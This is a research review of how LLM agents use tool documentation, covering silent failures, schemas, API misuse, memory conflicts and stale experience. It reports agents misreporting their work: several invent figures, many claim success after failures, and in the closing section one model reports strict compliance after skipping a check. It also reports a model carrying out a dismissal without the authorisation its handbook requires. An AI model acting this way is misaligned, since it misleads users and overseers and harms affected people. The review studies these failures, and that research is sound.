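All 88 failures occurred because the description left out a relevant detail, not because the models misread it. The models used a sensible default that happened to be wrong. When the description did include the detail, they usually followed it. For example, when asked for people with a "verified" email address, they sent the accepted term, `valid`, in all 23 attempts.

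Li and colleagues conclude that the fix is "one line of schema". That line both told the models the accepted terms for the first time and made the terms machine-checkable. The second row of the table suggests that telling the models the terms accounted for most of the drop in silent failures. With the full list in prose, silent failures fell to 5%, and moving the list into the schema removed most of the rest.

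The test also counted silent failures, not correct answers. The list of accepted department terms has no obvious entry for engineers, so an agent that has to choose from it might send `it` or `product`, receive plenty of records and report the wrong people.

For example, a car-listing service described its vehicle condition parameter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got ordinary used cars. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade, and SilentProbe can't detect it because the call is valid and the results match the filter. Listing every accepted value in the schema removed the problem, but only because the list contained the right term.

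Leaving a parameter's accepted values undocumented does little harm when agents can guess them. A third service accepted standard language codes that its documentation didn't list, and every model used `en`, `es` and `fr` correctly.

### What the agents told users

A silent failure harms the user only if it affects the agent's answer. The researchers ran 192 complete tasks, in which the model could see the results and try again. In 94 of them, the last search found nothing because of the mismatched term.

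In 41% of these 94 cases, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without qualification. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12%, the agent invented a figure, such as 120,000 people working in human resources. Most answers included some caution.

Only 11 of the 94 tried another value, and none found a working one. For security staff, they tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the accepted term was `it`. One agent removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records. The researchers count these retries as detections, which gives a rate of 12%. This is probably too low, because one of the cautious answers suggested that the department value might need to be different, so that agent had noticed the likely cause.

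*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which used artificial faults, found that agents were more aware of problems. Across 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated a reported error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a well-formed wrong value as a problem 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% may be general suspicion.

Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. Dip and colleagues built a check that tests a count by splitting it in two. If a service applies its filters correctly, then

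N(size and vp) + N(size and not vp) = N(size)

where N is the number of records that match. Suppose 100 people work at companies of the right size and 30 of them are vice presidents. The two counts on the left should be 30 and 70. If the service ignores the seniority filter, both are 100, and the sum can't be right.

In a test with seven open models and deliberately faulty tools, agents gave a wrong count 74.0% of the time. Warning them that the count had failed a check reduced this only to 70.1%. When the software withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, but the agents then nearly always answered that they couldn't determine the count. The warning's effect varied among newer models. It cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

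### The same facts in prose and in a schema

A test can separate the effect of a schema from the effect of extra information only if both versions of the documentation contain the same facts. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) generated both versions from a single definition of each tool. A third version used the same schema and added detailed error messages. The agent had between 3 and 12 steps to solve software problems using logs, configuration files and a small code repository.

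| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced invalid calls by about 31%, but the agent then made more valid calls that achieved nothing. Its choices may not have become worse, because the study counts a call as unhelpful only if it is valid. Some poor choices that would have been invalid calls without the schema may have become valid but unhelpful ones.

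The detailed error messages made no difference, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' view that such messages allow an agent to repair a call. But Sigdel and Baral tested only one model, on eight tasks that it never solved. It had half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually run agents. Li and colleagues compared the content of the two kinds of message but didn't measure how often agents recovered after each. Resolving the disagreement would require a test with a capable model and identical information in both versions.

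### Finding faulty documentation automatically

SilentProbe starts from calls that break a constraint, whereas *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) starts from requests a user might make and looks for those where the documentation misleads an agent.

One part of the program searches for crashes by running a tool on generated inputs until some cause errors. A language model then writes realistic requests that would lead an agent to send those inputs. In the paper's example, a map search fails on any text of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its description. The program exposes this failure with a request containing a very long list of addresses.

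The other part looks for wrong answers. It words the same request in several ways, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". With good documentation, these should lead to equivalent calls and results. The program reports a fault only if both the calls and the results differ and a language model judges the answer to be far from the expected one.

This second method flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests, mostly for tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents. The researchers inspected the flagged requests by hand and confirmed 622 wrong answers, so 46% were false alarms. Two simpler methods, in which a language model just wrote test requests and judged the answers, had false alarm rates of 91% and 92%. A confirmed wrong answer doesn't prove that the documentation was at fault, because the inspection checked only whether the answer fitted the request.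 A bug in the tool or an agent's mistake can also cause a wrong answer.

In one case, an agent used a search tool for PubMed, a database of medical papers, but the tool's description didn't mention PubMed's syntax for publication dates. Asked for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology, the agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper from September 2024. After the researchers added the syntax to the description, the agent wrote a correct date filter and found a paper from November 2020.

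They also had a language model rewrite the documentation of three sets of tools, with and without the failures ToolFuzz had found. The table gives the share of tasks an agent based on GPT-4o-mini then completed.

| Tools | Original text | Rewritten without the failures | Rewritten with the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
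| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Rewriting alone helped every time, as the middle column shows. Knowledge of the failures added another three to five points. That is a modest gain, and the GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so its four points are about two tasks.

### Rewriting documentation by trial and error

DRAFT, one of the rewriting methods that Huang tested, comes from Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*. It goes through the same cycle for each tool:

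1. A language model reads the current documentation, invents a request and calls the tool. If the request is too similar to an earlier one, the model has to invent another.
2. The model compares the result with the documentation and suggests corrections.
3. It rewrites the text and proposes what to try next.

The cycle ends after five rounds, or earlier if the text has almost stopped changing. To measure this, DRAFT averages two scores for successive versions, one for similar meaning and one for shared wording:

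Δ = (similarity of meaning + overlap of words) / 2

It stops when Δ exceeds 0.75. Performance improved over the first few rounds and then declined, and the researchers suspect this was because later rounds added redundant text. On one set of film-related tasks, GPT-4o made the right sequence of tool calls in 88% of cases with the early stop and 80% without it.

The next table shows the share of tasks in which each model made the right sequence of calls, before and after GPT-4o rewrote the documentation. Extra calls between the right ones didn't count as errors.

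| Model | Film database | Music service | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% → 62.0% | 24.6% → 43.9% | 35.0% → 47.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.0% → 86.0% | 26.3% → 66.7% | 41.0% → 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% → 88.0% | 28.1% → 70.2% | 37.0% → 51.0% |

All three models benefited from text that GPT-4o had written from its own experience, which supports the idea that facts about a tool carry over between models. The large gains on the music service need some caution, though, because GPT-4o already reached 64.9% there with the original documentation when it could back up and try a different sequence of calls.

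Three doctoral students compared the old and new texts for a sample of 50 cases. They never found the original more accurate, and they judged the new text more accurate in 30% of cases from the film and music services and 56% from ToolBench. But DRAFT's stopping rule measures only whether the text has stopped changing, so it can accept a false description. If a service ignores a filter and returns plausible records, the model may well conclude that the filter works. SilentProbe would catch this because it repeats the call without the filter, which DRAFT's cycle doesn't require.

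### Facts that trial and error can't easily reveal

Some tools are hard to understand even after many calls. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn about two kinds of tools. Some could be described properly but haven't been, while others, such as search engines, behave in ways that are hard for anyone to describe.

Their own method, ToolObserver, lets an agent attempt whole tasks and has a second model revise the tool descriptions based on what happened. For the chess and search tasks below, the second model also learns the correct answer or how well the agent did, much as in Lu and colleagues' DocsChisel. For the function calls, it sees only what the tools return. These are the results for GPT-5:

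| Task and measure | Poor documentation | After ToolObserver | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls without parameter information: tasks completed | 0% | 86% | 95% |
| Chess programs for different phases of the game: best one chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess programs of different strength: best one chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Research with nine specialised search tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
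| The same tools plus a general search: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

The agent worked out most of what it needed to make valid function calls, probably because each attempt returned an error or a usable result. It learned far less about which chess program was strongest, even over many games. A single suggested move reveals little about a program's strength, and even a weak program can beat a weak opponent. When the documentation stated the programs' strengths, which an author can do in one sentence, GPT-5 chose the best program every time.

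### What belongs in the schema

The case for moving a constraint from prose into the schema is strong when the constraint is a fixed list, a format or a range. A list guides the model's choice, and software can reject the few calls that ignore it. In Li and colleagues' study, models that had the accepted values in the schema sent a value outside the list in only 3 of 395 calls. A validator can also return the accepted values in its error message, which it can't do if they appear only in prose.

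But the list has to be right. If "used or new" had been copied into the car-listing tool's schema, the validator would have rejected `cpo`, a value that the service accepts. An incomplete schema blocks every agent from using the missing values, so it does more harm than an incomplete sentence, which misleads only some agents. Testing the service helps, but it can't guarantee a complete list. Li and colleagues found the accepted terms by trying many candidates, so their lists may lack terms they didn't try.

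Many other facts about a tool fit poorly into a schema, or not at all:

| Fact | What a schema can do |
|---|---|
| An end date is required whenever there is a start date | State the rule and enforce it |
| Priority 4 is the most urgent | Replace the numbers with named values such as `urgent` |
| A date filter inside a search text needs special syntax | Check the general pattern, but not whether the filter is the right one |
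| This tool is for medical papers, not news | Nothing |
| The tool also sends the user's search to an outside company | Nothing |
| Cancel a booking only after looking it up | Nothing, because the rule covers two calls |

In one test, Dip and colleagues changed one filter name in the documentation of nine real services, and agents then gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time. A strict schema for the calls reduced this to 28.6%. Most of the remaining errors came from services such as PubMed's, where the filters are part of a longer search text that passes the schema as one valid string.

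Side effects are a more serious omission because they can make a correct call harmful. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also stores the city in the user's profile and reports the search to an analytics service. An agent could not learn about either effect from the schema of the tool's only parameter, even if that schema were flawless. The researchers' program, which uses a language model to compare descriptions with code, found inconsistencies of various kinds in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. MCP's hints can indicate that a tool changes something or contacts outside parties, but not what it changes or whom it contacts.

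An author therefore still needs prose to explain purpose, meaning and side effects, and can repeat a listed constraint there to say what each value means. Rules that span several calls need a check in the tool itself. For example, a cancellation function can require the agent to look up the booking first. Researchers have also used this approach to close gaps in airline and retail policies.

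## API misuse and remembered usage

A programmer calling a function in a software library faces much the same problem as an agent calling a tool. Both must pick the right function and fill in its parameters according to someone else's rules. Researchers call breaking those rules API misuse. Code-writing models are useful for studying it because their training covered many libraries, and they often rely on recalled usage, which can differ from the documentation.

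*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that human developers eventually replaced only 22% of their uses of deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against and may later remove. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite Martin Robillard's research on how developers learn APIs, which found that people rely heavily on code examples and struggle when an example doesn't fit what they want to do. Language models also keep using deprecated functions and struggle with examples that don't fit the task.

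### Kinds of misuse

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, define a misuse as a call that violates an API's documented contract or the commonly expected rules for using it. They took 3,000 functions each from Python and Java code on GitHub, hid either the function's name or its parameters, and had three code-completion models fill the gap. Where a model's answer differed from the original programmer's, they classified the difference by hand. These are the results in Python for Qwen2.5-Coder, the most accurate of the three:

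| What the model did | Example | Share of differing function names | Share of differing parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a real function that does the wrong job | Absolute values instead of the length of a vector | 23.6% | 6.5% |
| Invented a function or parameter | A "set cubic" function that doesn't exist | 29.4% | 23.0% |
| Left out something required | A missing second parameter | 8.1% | 25.4% |
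| Added something unnecessary | Initialising a program that is already initialised | 6.4% | 10.7% |
| Gave an acceptable alternative | | 32.5% | 34.4% |

Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced the original function name in 85.4% of the Python cases and the original parameters in 80.2%. Roughly 10% of its function names and 13% of its parameters were misuses.

The models saw the surrounding code but no documentation, so these errors come from memory and guesswork, not misreading. Some of the "invented" items were things no model could have known. In one example, the model gave the wrong name for a list of menu titles in an Android app because the app defines that name in a separate file the model didn't see. Zhuo and colleagues left out outdated functions because a short piece of code doesn't show which version of a library it was written for.

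### Functions that have gone out of date

Models learn outdated functions because their training data contains code written over many years. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this code mixes old and current usage of the same library, and that a model can keep recommending the old form after the library has changed. Both this paper and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cite a finding that 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 produced were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones.

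Specifying the library version in the request doesn't solve the problem by itself. In GitChameleon, a 2024 benchmark that Xu and colleagues cite in *Experience Rot*, models had difficulty writing code for a given version. Supplying the documentation for a change works better, but it isn't a complete solution. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), documentation made models significantly more likely to use the updated function, yet they often left it out or used the old one. More than half of the failures to run came from wrong API usage, such as passing wrong parameters or assuming behaviour that the function doesn't have. Prompting the models to reflect on their answers helped.

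### How far documentation helps

Chen and colleagues measured how much documentation helps models use unfamiliar libraries. They chose four Python libraries that relatively few projects use and made a small programming task for each of 1,017 functions. In one condition, a search program retrieved the five documentation pages that best matched each task. In another, the model received only the right page. The table shows average success across four models for Ibis, one of these libraries, and for Pandas, which is very widely used.

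| Library | No documentation | Five retrieved pages | The right page only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 19.3% | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Pandas | 56.3% | 80.0% | 91.0% |

The gains are large, but the tasks were easier than they would normally be. The researchers built each task from a code example that the documentation page still included, so the right page contained the answer. They did this to find the upper limit of what documentation can do.

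It also affects their finding that examples matter more than descriptions or parameter lists. When they deleted the examples, the success rate of the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. The rate fell partly because the search program no longer found the right page, and partly because the answer had been deleted along with the examples.

A fairer test used 133 functions from a library called Ivy and gave each page an example that differed from the task:

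| Model | No documentation | Full page | Page without the example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Documentation still helped every model, but the two weakest did much better without the example. They tended to copy it even where their task differed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B sometimes did too. In one task that needed an option set to "SAME", it copied "VALID" from the example. It got the task right after the researchers added four more examples, two with each value. The last model in the table reasons at length before it answers, and its reasoning showed it adapting the example to the task, though it solved only two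 more tasks with the example than without it.

Models still made some errors even when they had the right documentation page and a matching example. One function for calculating a moving standard deviation has eight parameters, and none of the models in the main test used it correctly.

In the most useful experiment for understanding memory, the researchers made the documentation false by adding the prefix `func_` to the function names in the code examples while leaving the libraries unchanged. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's success by 37% in relative terms on the four less common libraries, but by 1% on Pandas. The model had presumably learned the real Pandas names in training and ignored the false ones. Relying on remembered names helped it here, but would have produced errors if Pandas had really renamed its functions.

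### When memory and text disagree

Researchers use the term "context-memory conflict" for cases where the text in front of a model contradicts what it learned in training. Early results seemed inconsistent. In one experiment, models kept the answer from training about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the text about 96% of the time.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. The first experiment swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

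Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 trivia questions, each preceded by a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the false statement, introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Here the models also resisted more when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer 84.6% of the time on obscure subjects and 53.8% on popular ones.

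These were single sentences that directly answered the question, which makes them easier to follow than a reference page. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used longer passages and varied what the model had to do with them. They identified questions that a model answered consistently, then wrote or selected passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

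A contradiction between the passage and the model's memory hardly mattered when the task was just to copy out the relevant sentence, but it did matter when the task required understanding the passage. GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, yet its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages it agreed with. The passage also affected its answers when it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was then 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction.

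So models don't consistently follow either source. A current model will usually follow a clear statement placed right next to the question, but less reliably if it has to interpret the text, already holds a firm belief, or has just committed to an answer. All three conditions often hold when an agent reads tool documentation, since it may have used the tool a minute earlier.

A tool's output can also conflict with what a model remembers. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had models answer each question once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 14.1% of cases. The tool-based answer was right in 7.2% of all cases, the remembered one in 2.7%, and neither in 4.2%, so always trusting either source would have produced some wrong answers.

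### Calling a tool by its old name

Models also tend to name the same tool for a given request, even when they can't see which tools are available. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave six models ordinary requests but hid the list of tools, and sampled ten answers to each. On average, the tool a model named most often for a request made up between 61% and 78% of its answers, although the prompt never mentioned it.

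The researchers then tested two small models with the tool list provided. With the original tools, Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 22.8% of requests, and Qwen 3.5 9B for 19.4%. When an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the right one, the rates rose to 50.4% and 47.6%. The stronger a model's habit, the more often it erred after such a change, but strong habits did no harm when they matched the available tools.

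Five existing methods for preventing wrong calls reduced errors on the tools they had been tuned on but increased errors after the name change, apparently by strengthening the habit.

Qi and colleagues' own method, EscapeGuard, detects signs of such a conflict in the model's internal activity and then increases the weight the model gives to the tool names and descriptions in its context. After the name change, this reduced the error rates to 8.6% and 6.8% without adding any text. The context evidently already contained the information the models needed, but they were making too little use of it.

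### A service that changes between two tasks

An agent can also pick up habits from its own work after training. Many agents keep conversation histories, notes or scripts to reuse what worked before. *Experience Rot*, the November 2026 paper that reported the conflicting Todoist priorities, tests what happens when a tool changes after the agent has saved these records.

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. The main changes were:

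| What changed | One version | The other version | Can the tool definition show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a field | `attendees` | `guests` | Yes |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | Yes |
| Allowed values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | Yes |
| Priority direction | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday numbering | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month numbering | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
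| Unit of duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

Each test ran as follows:

1. The agent completed an earlier task, such as scheduling a meeting, on one version of the service. If it failed, it started again, up to ten times.
2. A similar final task followed in the same conversation. For some agents the service was unchanged, so their experience was valid. For others it had switched to the other version, so their experience was outdated. A comparison group got only the final task.
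3. A program checked what the service had stored.

After the changes, a call in the old form got the same success message as a correct one, as happens with some of the live services that SilentProbe tested. The service ignored unknown fields, and if a number's meaning had changed, it applied the new meaning. The agent could always search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored.

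The researchers ran 12,624 tests with six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. They preregistered most of the design and predictions, but not the tests with incomplete documentation. The table shows success on the final task.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: gives a value's range or type but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
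| Complete: only the reference page lists the fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: the tool definition lists them too | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: the reference page explains what a number means | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience relied on their default assumptions. All of them succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% did when it was month 0. Valid experience supplied the missing fact, because the user had stated it in an earlier request, such as "For this service, priority 4 is the highest". After an unannounced change made that fact false, every agent's first attempt still followed it.

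When the current documentation doesn't settle a question and the only statement about it in the conversation is one that used to be true, an agent that relies on that statement hasn't misread anything. When the documentation is complete, relying on the old statement is a misreading, because the agent could have found the correct answer with one search or in the tool definition it already had. In one run, the definition listed `guests`, but the agent wrote `attendees` as it had before, and the calendar stored a meeting with no participants.

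The agents told the user the task was done in 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation and in 92% of the failures with incomplete documentation. They had some reason to, since the service had returned "accepted", but the user would have no reason to check the work.

Another change, to the mail client's default recipients for a reply, did no harm. The default switched from the sender alone to everyone in the conversation, or the reverse, but the experienced agents specified the recipients each time, so the default never applied.

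### Why experienced agents stopped looking

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the reference page listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience searched in at most 6% of runs, and no more often when their experience was outdated. This makes sense, because a silent change gives no sign that anything is different.

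The agents were copying their own earlier calls, not only an old reference page. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks where the field name or structure was visible in the tool definition, the agent never opened the documentation. In 61% of those cases, it still repeated the old field in the final task. One GLM agent noticed that the new definition no longer listed `duration_minutes`, then reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

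Success depended mostly on whether the agent looked at the result. In the tests where the definition listed the new fields or values, or where only the reference page explained the new meaning of a number, 97 agents used the old form and then read back what the service had stored, and 94 of them corrected the error. Another 184 used the old form and didn't read it back, and 183 of them failed.

The averages hide large differences between models. In these tests, Qwen3.8-Flash read back the result every time and always succeeded, although 88% of its first attempts used the old form. MiniMax-M3 never read anything back and succeeded in 5% of cases.

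Xu and colleagues compare this with the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people keep using a method that has worked even when a simpler one is available. They claim that the behaviour is similar, but not that it has the same cause.

### Notes, scripts and longer histories

Agents often carry experience from one task to the next as a note or a script. The researchers tested these forms with final tasks that needed information from an earlier task, such as who belonged to "my review panel".

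| Where the agent kept its experience | Success when valid | Success when outdated |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 100% | 47% |
| A memory file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% |
| The three most relevant entries from that file | 96% | 76% |
| A reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Agents with outdated experience named the right people or other details in at least 95% of first attempts, but many of those attempts put them in the wrong field. Notes did less damage than a full conversation, and agents with notes searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2%. The paper doesn't establish why, but a note is shorter and doesn't contain the exact call, which may leave an agent less certain of the format.

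More experience made agents less likely to cope with the change. With one earlier task in the conversation, 46% coped, compared with 33% with three and 26% with ten.

### Three causes and their remedies

An agent can fail after a change because it didn't look at the documentation, because it had the right text and didn't use it, or because the text lacked the answer. The first write looks the same in all three cases, so it takes a test of remedies to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues tried several on agents with outdated experience:

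| What they added | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete documentation** | | |
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice that the service had been updated | 50% | 3.9 |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
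| The documentation itself, in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 |
| The documentation itself, in the user's request | 99% | 2.9 |
| The stored record, returned after every write | 79% | 4.6 |
| An instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |
| **Incomplete documentation** | | |
| Nothing | 23% | 4.8 |
| An instruction in the request to read the documentation first | 25% | 5.1 |
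| An instruction in the request to check the stored result and correct it | 69% | 10.6 |

(The system prompt is the standing set of instructions that precedes the conversation.)

Only 7% of agents looked anything up before their first write when the notice about the update pointed them to the documentation. When the request itself told them to read it, every agent searched and 99% succeeded. The agents could understand the documentation but had not opened it without that instruction.

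The system prompt's instruction backfired. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but 4% of the final ones. By the final tasks, the conversation contained a reference page for the old version, which probably made the agents more confident in the old form. One GLM agent reasoned that it could search again but already knew the format "from the previous search".

Even when the tool definition listed the new field or value, the agent failed about half the time. Adding the whole reference page to the system prompt or the tool description raised success by less than ten points, but putting the same page in the request solved the problem. This fits Jeripity Venkata's trivia results, in which models mostly accepted a contradicting statement placed right before the question. It also fits Qi and colleagues' result, since their method worked by making models give more weight to definitions they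 had already been given.

Agents also overlooked stored records. When every write returned the stored record, 77 agents still failed. Of those, 59 had received a record that showed the error but did not try again.

When the documentation was incomplete, all agents read it as instructed, but only 25% succeeded because it didn't contain the answer. Checking the result raised the success rate to 69%, since an agent that sees "Lowest" where it wanted "Highest" can try another number. This trial and error more than doubled the number of model calls. It's also a poor method for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, because the agent discovers a mistake only after making it.

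The same three causes explain the coding failures. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed 11.8% of tasks because the search program hadn't found the right page, and passed them when given that page. It failed on the function with eight parameters because it didn't use the text it had. Where the page lacked the necessary information, reading it more carefully would not have helped.

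Agents copied an old field or value in 69% of first attempts when the new one was in the tool definition, but in 99% when only the documentation covered the change. Tool authors could therefore help somewhat by using named values instead of numbers. Rejecting unknown fields should help more, because a silent change would then produce an error message, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

### How often checking is worth it

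The experiment changed the service in every run with outdated experience, usually within one conversation. Real services rarely change between two requests a minute apart, so an agent that reuses a call that just worked will nearly always be right. Some of the apparent carelessness in these results is therefore a sensible way to save time.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of when looking is worthwhile. With valid experience, the instruction to read the documentation raised the average from 2.92 to 3.55 model calls, or 0.63 extra calls per task. With outdated experience and complete documentation, it raised success by 54 percentage points. Let d be the chance that the service has changed since the agent last used it, and suppose a silent failure costs as much as 100 model calls. Reading then pays if

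0.54 × d × 100 > 0.63

which means d has to be above about 1.2%. That would be too high for two requests in one conversation but easily reached by a memory file that is several months old. If the failure were a missed medical appointment, it would cost far more than 100 model calls, and the agent should look nearly every time.

How often agents check depends, at least roughly, on how many of their actions they can use for checking. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kazuki Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a rule that was no longer in force. The agents rarely consulted the rule's source when only two of their six actions could be checks, but did so in 88.7% of cases when four could be.

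### What is known of stronger models

*Experience Rot* tested six small or mid-sized models on simple services that changed in a single detail. None of the studies above repeats the test with the strongest current models.

The evidence on somewhat stronger models is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 usually gave up their own answer when a new source contradicted it, but that source was impossible to miss. GPT-5.2's memory interfered with its answers even when it was instructed to use only the passage. The closest evidence on changing tools comes from *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), which gave tools meaningless names and swapped some of those names between tasks. Many models kept testing assumptions that the swap had made false. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 sequences of tasks despite the swaps, but none when the researchers added random failures and time limits.

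In that test, a wrong call often produces a visible error or a strange result, so the test shows whether a model can recover once it knows that something has changed. When a change is silent, the model has to check without a failure to prompt it. Qwen3.8-Flash's perfect score suggests that catching silent changes depends more on a habit of reading back results than on general ability. A stronger model should do well if it has that habit, but could fail in the same way as the smaller ones if it relies on a success message.

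When this test is run on stronger models, the models should do the earlier task themselves. Many studies of agent memory instead give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. When Xu and colleagues did this, agents succeeded after a silent change 88% of the time if the history included a step that checked the result, because they copied the check along with the call. They succeeded 58% of the time without that step, and 46% of the time when they had made their own history.

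## Instruction-following research and conflicting texts

An agent given clear, current text may still not do what the text requires. Researchers who study instruction following measure how often this happens by giving a model explicit requirements and counting how many it meets.

### Requirements that a program can check

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, made it simple to count the instructions a model follows. It uses only requirements that a program can verify, such as "Include the keyword 'useful' in your response" (He, Zhang and colleagues, *ConInstruct*, 2025).

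Models follow most single instructions of this kind, but they often miss one when a request contains several. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that as the number of instructions in a request grows, the share of individual instructions a model follows changes relatively little, while the share of requests in which it follows all of them keeps falling. The second share would fall even if the first stayed constant. A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time, with independent errors, follows all of them 60% of the time when there are ten and 0.6% of the time when there are a hundred.

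Very long lists of instructions also seem to lower the success rate for each individual instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include. The strongest models' performance stayed about level up to a certain number of keywords, then declined more sharply.

### Rules for agents at work

Instructions for agents are longer, and many apply only under certain conditions or to certain tools. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real applications, with an average of about 12 requirements per instruction. The best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions perfectly. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 12 requirements would get a similar result, about 28% (0.9¹²).

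*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 217 tasks, with rules spread over system prompts, user requests, project files and skill files. Language models judged each run against a list of about 33 checks. Eight models from late 2025 passed 80% to 86% of the checks on average, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. If the best model's errors had been independent, it would have passed every check in less than 1% of tasks (0.856³³ ≈ 0.006), so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the runs. When the researchers told four of the models which checks they had failed, the share of faultless runs rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, so some of the failures were probably oversights that the models could correct.

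*HANDBOOK.md*, by Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), is the most demanding test of long documents. It has 65 tasks set in fictional companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Each handbook has its own thresholds and responsible people, so a model can't rely on a version it remembers. Programs check 824 criteria, including whether the agent did anything the handbook forbids.

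In June 2026, the best model met every criterion in 21.9% of its attempts. In July, the newly released Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2%. When attempts with one failed criterion also counted as successes, the score of June's best model rose to about 46%, but the failed criterion was often an important one, such as an approval.

In one task, only two named people can authorise a dismissal under the handbook. A vice-president who is not one of them orders an employee's dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for written authorisation from the two people, found none, and went ahead. In another task, laboratory results expire after six months, and the patient's result was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the insurance request without opening the result, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

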